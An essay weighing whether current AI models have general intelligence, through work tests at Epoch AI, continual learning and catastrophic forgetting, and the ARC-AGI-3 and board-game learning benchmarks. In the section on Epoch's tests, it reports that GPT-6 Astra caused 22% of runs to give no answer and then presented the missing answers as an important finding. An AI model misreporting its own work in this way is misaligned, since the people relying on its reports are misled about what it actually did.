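Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that can't remember anything new could lose only a tenth of the marks, and Reynolds doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. The coherence-based measure deals with this by using averages that drop sharply when any one score is low. In working memory, for example, GPT-5 scored 100 for text, 0 for sound, 25 for images and 50 for combinations of these. The ordinary average is 43.8, while the geometric mean, which multiplies the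 four scores and takes the fourth root, is 1.9. Strictly, a score of 0 should make the geometric mean zero, so the 0 must have been replaced with a small number, and the result depends on how small that number is. Reynolds's objection is sound, but a formula under which one missing skill cancels almost everything else goes too far the other way, because a deaf person would do very badly on it.

These scores are now out of date for most abilities. GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 169 by October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Several of the other scores have probably risen since. The zero for storage is different because it follows from the models' fixed weights.

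### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Ability tests measure mental skills separately, but a job requires people to combine them. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a test of six models on work that its staff do. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general capability. A single score for general ability therefore did not reflect a large difference in usefulness, at least at one organisation.

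An October round tested slightly older models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Graders checked its work against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work, and the score is the share of requirements that the model met.

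Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% doesn't mean 65% of the work is done. The models may have met the easier requirements, and a human editor would have rejected or returned their work on every one of these tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow but produced a chart cluttered with far too much information.

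Both models did better at coding and data analysis, where the instructions were clear. Epoch had removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. In the November round, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

The test is small, and most well-educated adults would also fail to meet its standard on their first day. But its results agree with those of other tests of paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human judges compare the agents' work with a professional's. When the index first appeared, the best agent matched the professional on only 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5,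 about twice the figure for Opus 4.8.

AI models' abilities are uneven even within a single profession. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's own researchers, reports that agents complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a model's training, but only 35% of those that involve starting it and 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models. People's abilities are uneven too, but an engineer who can monitor a training run can usually start one.

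### The case that human-level AI is already here

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks looked at the same kind of model and reached the opposite conclusion. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, they argue that the evidence clearly shows AI already has human-level intelligence. They say that a general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect or master every field, since no human does, and that today's language models already meet any standard we would reasonably apply to a person.

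Goldfeder and colleagues reject the article's claim that language alone can be enough for intelligence. They cite a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. The test requires both physical ability and reasoning. A paralysed person who can tell a helper where to look for the coffee is no less intelligent for being unable to pour it. Similarly, a machine shows a lack of intelligence if it can't work out where people keep coffee, but not if it fails because its gripper slips.

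Chen and colleagues are right that many people set a higher standard for machines than for one another. The best models equal or exceed most individuals in breadth of knowledge and on problems that can be solved in one sitting. Chen and colleagues' conclusion is less convincing for work that lasts months. Hendrycks and colleagues also take a single person as the standard, but they require every ability on their list. A person who could form no new lasting memories would struggle to keep most jobs. The two groups disagree mainly about whether great strength in some abilities can make up for the absence of another, and less about what models can do.

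### Four proposed differences

Critics have proposed several ways models still differ from people. Some may be gaps in degree, where models do the same thing but less well. A gap in kind would be an ability that people have and models with current designs lack altogether.

AI models seem to fall far short of humans in physical skill, but in degree rather than in kind. LeCun pointed out at Davos that AI could pass the bar exam but there were still no domestic robots. Ten months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 could control robots on tasks for which it had no specific training, such as unscrewing a bottle cap and solving a puzzle cube. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's announcement that the model also beat most specialised robot systems on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. These are the developer's own results, and a simulation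 is much more forgiving than a real kitchen. But a model trained mostly on text and images can evidently apply some of what it learned to movement, which suggests that physical skills are not out of reach for such models.

Models are worse than experts at judging their own work. In the Epoch test, they tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a closer study of this problem, in which researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

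The agents had reviewed their own drafts many times and identified many of the faults that the experts later found. But they responded mainly by adding caveats, and they kept working on unpromising ideas. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget unspent. They could often criticise their own work, so their main failure was in not acting on the criticism. The experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach.

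This also seems to be a difference of degree, because models do correct themselves when they get a clear signal. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that Anthropic has used Claude to cut the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Claude had a clear signal because a program can check whether the shorter proof is still valid. There is no such check for whether a research question is still worth another week.

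New ideas are harder to assess, because people rarely agree on what counts as one. Hassabis considers coming up with an important conjecture much harder than proving one. Models can now prove conjectures well enough to settle famous open problems, but people came up with most of those problems.

When AI agents choose their own questions, they are less original than professional researchers. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports on 936 studies by AI agents, for which people chose only the broad themes. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, the agents' studies scored higher for rigour and clarity, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, against 89% of the human papers. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) similarly reports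 that OpenAI's researchers said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come mostly from people, although one pretraining specialist credited an agent with important suggestions.

One study in five is well above zero, so this is also a difference in degree. The comparison is with trained scientists, who are themselves specialists. Most people never publish a new scientific concept, yet their minds are still considered general.

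Lasting memory comes closest to being a difference in kind between people and AI models. A person who practises a skill automatically gets better at it and usually keeps the improvement. A general model has only the notes that its harness keeps, which are often enough for facts and preferences. A note that reliably changes what a model does is a kind of memory, and people use diaries too, though Reynolds regards such aids as a way to fake persistence.

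Skills are harder to write down. Someone can read every book about the violin and still play badly, and notes on good graphic design may help a model about as much as Epoch's examples helped Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also found signs, in a test with a complex board game, that models struggle to learn from experience. Neural networks can learn new skills when developers train their weights, but present models have no way to do this for themselves while they work. If an editor tells a human designer that a chart is too cluttered, the designer will rarely make that mistake after a few months. Fable 5.1 will make it for every new client unless someone adds the correction to its notes or trains its successor to do better.

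## The argument that general ability requires learning from experience

Some AI researchers argue that minds are general because they learn from experience. On this view, AI models will stay narrower than a person as long as they can't keep learning on the job, however many tasks they already perform.

### From Turing's child machine to the era of experience

Alan Turing (1950) had a practical reason to prefer a machine that learns. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so a program of that size would have taken sixty people fifty years, even if they discarded nothing. He suggested instead writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain, like a new notebook, had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank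 sheets".

Turing had taught one such machine a few things with rewards and punishments, but he saw that they convey little information. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows to learn it. A teacher therefore also needs a way to tell the pupil things. Language models get both kinds of teaching. In pretraining, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gets up to about 17 bits of information each time it learns which token came next. In reinforcement learning where a checker marks each solution right or wrong, it may get a single bit for a solution thousands of tokens long.

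*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, a 2017 article by Brenden Lake and three colleagues, showed how slow trial and error can be by comparing a DeepMind network with a professional player of Atari video games. The player practised each game for about two hours, and the network for about 924. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo, the network scored less than a tenth as much as the human. Lake and colleagues thought people learn quickly because they already understand objects, causes and other people's intentions. Someone who knows Frostbite can also play for a new goal, such as the lowest possible score, without learning the game again. But neural networks don't always need hundreds of hours. By 2021 a program called EfficientZero could beat the human score on a typical Atari game after two hours of play, though not on Frostbite.

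David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that developers had nearly used up the best human data and that imitating people would probably not take AI far beyond human ability. They wanted agents that learn over months or years from the results of their own actions. Results can be more informative than an expert's prediction, just as someone who eats a cake can report how it tastes while an expert who reads the recipe can only guess how good it is. Silver and Sutton's main example was AlphaProof, which started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more.

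Their forecast has held up in part. Reinforcement learning has since produced large gains in mathematics and programming, but mostly by training models before release on tasks that a program can check. They also said progress from human data alone was slowing, which fits OpenAI's pretraining figures at the time but not the rapid improvement since.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) make the most detailed recent proposal in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They say that models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed, because human engineers choose the data and decide how to train them. Their design has three parts. System A learns by observing, as babies become attuned to the sounds of their own language. System B learns by acting, as toddlers learn to walk. System M decides what to pay attention to, when to explore and which system should learn.

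System A predicts the results of an action, so System B has fewer possibilities to try. System B can in turn move a camera or pick up an object to get the data that System A most needs. Dupoux and colleagues call the design a blueprint and think fully autonomous learning systems with a broad scope are probably decades away.

### The premises, and three meanings of experience

None of these researchers sets out the whole argument in one place, but it can be put as five premises.

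1. General ability is the ability to acquire new skills, and a large stock of existing skills is no substitute.
2. A model in use can't acquire lasting skills, because its weights are fixed.
3. Developers can't simply let the weights keep changing, because new training erases old knowledge.
4. Present training methods need far more data than a single job provides.
5. People can acquire some valuable skills only on the job, and so would an AI.

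If all five are true, models of the present kind can't become as general as people.

"Learning from experience" can mean acting in the world and seeing what happens, changing a model's weights, or learning from little data. People do all three at once (with brain connections instead of weights), but a machine can do some without the others. AlphaZero acted and changed its weights, but it needed tens of millions of chess games. A language model that picks up a pattern from three examples in its input needs little data, but it neither acts nor changes its weights.

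| Meaning | General model in training | General model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Acting and seeing the results | Yes, mostly in simulations | Yes, if it has tools |
| Changing the weights | Yes | Normally no |
| Managing with little data | No | Often, within one session |

Silver and Sutton care most about acting. In a footnote, they allow an agent to adapt either by updating its weights or by using feedback in its context, so an agent with fixed weights could in principle meet their definition.

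### Is general ability the ability to learn?

François Chollet gave the best-known defence of this premise in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at one task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, a task that a system has learned to a given standard adds

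GD / (P + E)

to its score. GD is the generalisation difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. P is the relevant knowledge it started with, and E is the information it took in from experience. The full formula also averages over many tasks and weights them by importance.

Suppose a person and a program reach the same standard at a new card game with a difficulty of 10. Both start with 2 units of relevant knowledge. The person takes in 3 more from practice, so the difficulty divided by the total units is 10/5, or 2. The program takes in 498 more, so its ratio is 10/500, or 0.02.

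This is a good measure of a learner, but customers often care about something else. A tenant who needs a lease explained has no reason to care how much text the model needed to learn to explain one. A model that already knows Swahili doesn't have to learn it, but existing skills don't help with an office's unwritten rules or a program released last week. The premise is therefore too strong as a definition of general-purpose software, but it does describe what people can do with work that nobody prepared them for. Chollet's formula also scores a system the same whether it learns the card game within one session or by changing its weights.

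### Why a model in use stops learning

Developers freeze the weights partly because further training is hard to control. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, explain that new data usually have too large or too small an effect on a trained network. To add a lot of new data, developers have therefore most commonly discarded the network and trained another on the old and new data together. Each retraining of a large language model can cost millions of dollars.

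Fixed weights also have commercial advantages. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that tests, safety reviews and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights, so any change to the weights can invalidate them. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's Gabe Goodhart says that customers expect a system that worked yesterday to work today, and that a model that kept learning might behave differently for different users. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, malicious users could teach such a model to be racist. These reasons for keeping weights fixed would remain even if a model could learn without forgetting.

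The premise is accurate about the weights of ordinary commercial models. But "essentially nothing" is too strong if learning includes adapting within a session or using notes.

### How new training overwrites old knowledge

Researchers use the term "catastrophic forgetting" for when a neural network suddenly loses old knowledge while being trained on something new. It happens because the network uses the same weights for many things.

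Suppose a tiny network predicts whether an animal can fly. It has one weight for "bird" and another for "penguin", and it adds up the weights that apply. A score of 1 means the animal flies, and 0 means it doesn't. After training on robins, the "bird" weight is 1 and the "penguin" weight is still 0, so the network wrongly gives penguins a score of 1. If it now trains only on penguins, backpropagation lowers both weights equally, because both contributed equally to the error.

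| Training | "Bird" weight | "Penguin" weight | Robin's score | Penguin's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robins only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Robins, then only penguins | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Robins and penguins mixed | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The network now gives the right answer for penguins but an uncertain one for robins. If it then learns about ostriches in the same way, the robin's score halves again, to 0.25. The last row shows that two weights are enough to store both facts, so the network has enough capacity. It forgets because nothing in the new training preserves what it learned before.

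O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested this on a language model with 4 billion weights. They trained it, one fact at a time, on twenty invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked about the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when they had taught each fact by repeating it in two fixed formats, and 46% when they had used 24 varied examples for each fact.

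Whether the model could still answer questions about a fact depended mainly on how it learned later facts. It could answer 8–9% of the questions about an earlier fact after learning ten more by repetition, and 44–48% after learning ten more from varied examples. How it had learned the earlier fact made little difference.

Forgetting is partly a failure to use knowledge that is still in the weights. Training on a fact raises the probability the model gives to a statement of that fact. For facts on which the model taught by repetition later failed every question, a median of 69% of that increase remained.

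*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to the weights that score each possible next token. Each step of training a model on new text slightly lowers the scores of tokens that rarely appear in it. These small adjustments all go in the same direction, and Adam, a widely used training algorithm, magnifies them. A small change to Adam removed 39–68% of the forgetting in models with up to 12 billion weights, without making them worse at the new material.

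### Remedies for forgetting

Replay mixes old examples into the new training, as in the last row of the table. The most expensive form of replay is retraining the model on everything, but developers can save money by keeping only a sample of the old data or having the model generate substitutes. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that replays experience gathered while the model is in use. *A Deafening Silence* reports that replay and the change to Adam together removed 80% of the forgetting in one test with Korean text. However, the old data are often unavailable, especially to a firm adapting somebody else's model.

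Other methods protect the weights that matter most for old tasks. The best-known, elastic weight consolidation, came from DeepMind in 2017. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

loss = new-task loss + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the protection. In the example, the robin's score depends on the "bird" weight but not the "penguin" weight. The penalty therefore holds "bird" at 1 and lets "penguin" fall to −1, so the network gets both animals right without seeing another robin. DeepMind used the method to train one network on ten Atari games in turn. The network forgot much less than it did with ordinary training, but did not match ten networks trained separately. Protecting more weights also leaves fewer free for new tasks, unless developers enlarge the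 network.

Continual backpropagation addresses a different problem, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of simple tasks, such as telling cats from houses. The networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a network with no hidden layers, and sometimes worse. Many of their units had stopped responding to any input.

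Continual backpropagation occasionally resets a network's least-used units to random starting values. In one experiment it reset about one unit in the last layer every 200 training steps. Networks trained this way kept learning over thousands of tasks. The method also worked for a simulated ant-like robot that had to relearn to walk whenever the friction of the floor changed.

Sutton, a co-author of that paper, says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. The published experiments are weak evidence for that. When Dohare and colleagues added new categories of images, they kept training the networks on the old categories too, to leave forgetting out of the test. Their networks were also much smaller than today's language models. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually.

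*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, 2025) compares current models to people with a form of amnesia who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. In the paper's design, called Hope, some blocks of weights update often and adapt quickly, while others update rarely and keep knowledge for longer. If a fast block loses something useful, the model may be able to recover it from a slower one.

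Behrouz and colleagues adapted two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and taught them to sort text into a growing number of categories. The adapted models did better than both the originals, which relied on in-context learning, and models with elastic weight consolidation. In another test, models studied Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, and then translated from both into English. In-context learning worked for one language at a time but failed badly when the model studied them in sequence. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched the single-language results.

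*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) aims to reduce forgetting or even avoid it completely. Goodhart thinks the results don't solve the problem, and two languages are indeed a small test compared with years of varied work.

A good learner has to replace outdated beliefs without forgetting what is still true, but remedies that prevent forgetting can also stop a model from correcting itself. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on a model with 8 billion weights. The model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then to answer biology questions. One method rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights. The model's financial score rose by almost 40% under this method, but fell nearly to where it had started once the model moved on to biology. Only a method that trained the model to stay close to its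 previous version ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels. But methods of that kind had trouble replacing outdated facts from Wikipedia, a task on which reinforcement learning adapted best.

In November, Downes (2026) described *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, as a possible turning point. In the paper, a model with 27 billion weights chose which of them to change and repaired a version of itself that the researchers had deliberately damaged. Repairing a known fault is easier than learning a trade from months of unclear feedback, but the model did make a decision that engineers normally make.

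The premise that learning must erase old knowledge is therefore not true of all neural networks. It still mostly describes current practice, because nobody has shown a large general model learning from real work for months without serious losses of earlier knowledge.

### Words heard and words read

A child hears or reads roughly 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba pretrained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or some 27 trillion words, which is about 270,000 times as many as the child encounters.

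The comparison is a little unfair to the model, which learned over a hundred languages, several programming languages and a good deal of law and medicine. The BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests how much language a model can learn from at most 100 million words. Much of the text is speech to children, children's books and film subtitles. The 2023 winner, from the University of Oslo, picked the grammatical sentence from a pair about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 89% for people. The organisers reported that, on their tests, the best entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words.

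Learning grammar therefore doesn't require trillions of words. But these models went through the same text many times, partly replacing data with computing time, and those that used more computation generally did better in the 2024 contest. In 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text. The contest has narrowed the gap between models and children in grammar, but a model trained this way still has much less knowledge and reasoning ability than a 13-year-old.

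Wai Keen Vong, Lake and two colleagues went further in 2024 and trained a network on recordings from one child, a boy in Australia called Sam, who wore a head camera for a few hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The training data was 61 hours of video, about 1% of his waking life, with transcripts of what people said to him. The network learned to match words with what was in view when they were spoken. In a test using pictures from Sam's recordings, it picked the one of four that matched a word such as "ball" or "crib" 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web got 67% on the same test. With pictures of objects from other sources, Sam's network was right only about 35% of the time.

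This is good evidence that a network can learn the meanings of some words from a small amount of ordinary experience, without acting. But the network benefited from Sam's actions. He turned his head towards whatever interested him, so the thing that people were naming was often in the middle of the picture. In Dupoux and colleagues' terms, a human System B had collected the data for an artificial System A.

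### What evolution contributed

Supporters of present methods reply that a child's training began long before birth, through evolution. Dupoux and colleagues agree that no animal starts with a random network. Evolution has shaped the brain's structure, what babies pay attention to and when different parts of the brain learn most readily. On this view, pretraining corresponds to evolution, so it would be fairer to compare a child with a model that has already been pretrained.

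The size of the genome limits how much knowledge a child can inherit. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. The adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, about 16,000 for every bit in the genome. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, about seventy times as much as the genome. Evolution can't have stored a large body of facts in the genome, but it could have supplied a good starting structure and good rules for learning. A baby in France inherits no French vocabulary but learns it within a few years.

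The reply therefore explains part of the child's advantage, but the advantage remains. In Chollet's formula, inherited knowledge adds to P, which lowers people's efficiency score. But if P is small and useful for almost everything, people still score as very efficient. Pretrained models also learn quickly from information in their input. When O'Neill and colleagues put an invented fact in the prompt, the original model answered 91% of the questions correctly, though the marking was more lenient than in the tests of forgetting. Training the fact into the weights took several examples and worked less well.

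Developers also can't quickly get a better learner by copying evolution. Dupoux and colleagues would like to evolve the starting structure and System M in simulation, but each data point would be a whole simulated lifetime, and the process would need millions of them. Turing was more hopeful. He compared changes to his child machine with mutations, and pointed out that an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose the next mutation instead of waiting for chance.

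### Skills that nobody can rehearse

Needing a lot of data is an obstacle only if developers can't produce it cheaply. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that this is the case for many skills. In his terms, a task is verifiable if a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, and "grindable" if a model can make thousands of attempts from the same starting point. Programming is verifiable, and it is also grindable because a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a project.

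It is easy to check whether an AI agent has ordered something from a website, but harder to let it practise the task many times. Amazon would soon block a thousand agents that kept practising on its checkout page, so developers have to build copies of websites. This takes a lot of labour, which Patel thinks helps explain why AI's progress in using computers had been slow. He expects models to solve this by building the copies themselves. But nobody can build a copy of an election, a court case or a new company and run it a thousand times. The result may take years, and there is no way to go back and change one decision to see whether it mattered.

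Patel asks what training environment could make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson. Johnson lost his first Senate race in 1941 and won in 1948, so he had very few attempts to learn from. Sutton and Javed make the point more theoretically. Their big world hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so anything an agent learns is an approximation that it must keep updating.

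However, Johnson also learned from watching other politicians, and a general model is trained on thousands of accounts of campaigns. Turing cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that people can be educated without the usual senses if teacher and pupil can communicate. Her example counts against the idea that every skill requires the learner's own trial and error. The case for needing experience is strongest for knowledge that exists in only one place, such as which of a firm's clients will accept a late delivery.

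Patel also reports the opposing view, that models may not need to change their weights. Developers train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions, so training doesn't have to be efficient. Users need the model to learn quickly within a session, and reinforcement learning has been improving that. People often say that new employees are of little use for their first six months. If a model could hold six months of work in its input, it might not need anything more.

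Suppose an employee reads, hears and writes 30,000 words a day. Over six months, or 125 working days, that makes 3.75 million words, or about 5 million tokens. In early 2026 Transformer put the longest inputs at 1–2 million tokens. Six months of text is therefore only a few times too long, and good notes could shorten it greatly. Images of a screen use many more tokens than text, and ten years of work would be twenty times as long as six months.

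Storing information is also easier than using it. Patel quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a model trained on short inputs may get worse when it has to handle long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned in short exercises don't carry over reliably to long projects, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He also objects that what a model learns in one session is lost to all the others. By his estimate, AI companies use 30–50% of their computing power to serve users, and their models learn nothing lasting from it.

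A shared file of notes could carry some of those lessons from one session to the next, though not everything can be written down. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found that changing only the model's instructions was not enough in most of the situations tested. Changing the instructions did help an agent working in web applications that its own earlier actions had altered. The experiments used one small model, and larger models may use notes better.

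Amodei is more optimistic about learning itself. According to Transformer, he said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, expected larger systems to become indistinguishable from human learners without any special method. Amodei did not publish his evidence, and his company benefits if people believe him. But researchers have often expected a fundamental obstacle and then found that more training was enough, as Patel acknowledges happened with language processing.

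Whether more training will be enough this time depends on how far skills learned in simulations carry over to work that nobody can simulate. Patel calls this an open empirical question. If they carry over well, a model with fixed weights could learn a new job from its input and notes, and changing the weights would mainly make that learning easier to keep and share. If they don't, longer inputs will give the model a better record of its mistakes without making it much better at the job.

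## Tests of how well AI systems learn from experience

In 2026, several groups tested how much a model can learn from its input and notes alone. They all kept the model's weights fixed, so catastrophic forgetting could not occur.

A high score alone on such a test is weak evidence of learning, because the model may have been good at the task from the start. It helps to compare the same model's results with and without earlier experience. It also matters how much the new task differs from the one where the model learned the lesson. A model that gets better at one game over an afternoon has learned something, but a new employee also has to apply lessons from one project to the next.

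### Unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation bases its tests on Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Its third test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is a set of turn-based games in which nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to try things to work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for 458 members of the public, who had a single attempt at each game and the same information as the models. At least two people beat each of the 135 games, so ARC Prize calls the test 100% solvable by humans. That figure describes the group, and a typical person does much worse. On the 25 games with public results, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, compared with two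 of the fourteen who tried the hardest.

A player's score depends on how many actions they took on each level compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize first used the second-best person as the baseline, but a single lucky choice could decide that person's result, so it switched to the median of everyone who finished the level. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would no longer ruin the score for an otherwise excellent game. Together, these changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

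No model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026. The Decoder lists Gemini 3.1 Pro as the best, with 0.37%, while R&D World lists Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. In May GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol held the record with 7.8%, The Decoder reports, until Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

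OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed within about two months. Its best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to keep Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations. The table shows the scores at each level of reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before it acts.

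| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The weights were the same, so Astra could evidently work out most of the games but often failed to write down what it would need later. It also used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on the games it solved with both harnesses, probably because it had less to work out again.

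ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. However, the Provider Adapter seems to give a fairer comparison with people. Although the human players had no notepad, they remembered their reasoning between moves.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because even a model that solved a game might need far more exploration. Instead, the best models tend either to fail to work out a game at all or to work it out and then play about as efficiently as people.

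Counting actions doesn't measure the computing done between them. The run that scored 99.9% cost nearly $19,000, while people were paid about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Counting actions also doesn't measure what a player already knew, which Chollet's formula counts against the player. By the time Astra came out, anyone could study the 25 public games, and people had submitted nearly a million scorecards for them. The scored games were different, but outsiders don't know how much Astra had practised on similar games.

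Other leading models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon in October, then 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. These figures are much closer to Astra's scores with the Provider Adapter than to its scores with the Standard harness, so they probably depend on similar help with memory.

Smaller models are still far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, though it solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the model infers a rule from a few fixed examples. Finding a pattern in supplied examples is apparently much easier than deciding what to try.

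ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is AGI, and had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Office work is seldom like that, and Astra fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. The notes also last for only one game, so a model can get full marks without using what it learned in earlier games.

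### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether models improve when they play the same game repeatedly. It uses an obscure board game, played mostly with cards, about exploring a wilderness. The model plays the first five days of the campaign ten times and has to discover the 21 objectives for itself. Only the better of its last two playthroughs counts, so it can use the first eight to explore.

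A playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, and a model can't keep the whole record in its input. When the input reaches a set length, usually 250,000 tokens, the harness condenses it. The model has to write a detail in its notes to be sure of keeping it.

In the first experiments, the models' scores stayed roughly flat over repeated play. Epoch then recruited 15 people to play through a text interface under similar conditions, and 13 stayed to the end. Epoch offered them a bonus for reaching 10 objectives, which it labelled "better than AI", and a larger one for reaching 15. The best person reached all 21. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to score above the median person on average, and it occasionally matched the best person.

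Astra's first results depended heavily on one card, which lets a player avoid much of the planning of travel and rest. Earlier models had used the card but hadn't exploited its full power. The best human player had also exploited it. Epoch considers the strategy legitimate but banned the card to measure more than the discovery of one trick. Astra's published score comes from the game without the card, while the human players had an easier game because they played before the ban.

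Epoch separates learning from starting skill by running the same model again with only two playthroughs, both of which count toward its score. A model that reaches 12 objectives after practice and 10 without it has gained two, regardless of how it compares with people. In July these gains were negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from practice in one version of the experiment, and other leading models were gaining two or three. Increasing the number of playthroughs from ten to eighteen made little difference, so Epoch stopped the longer runs.

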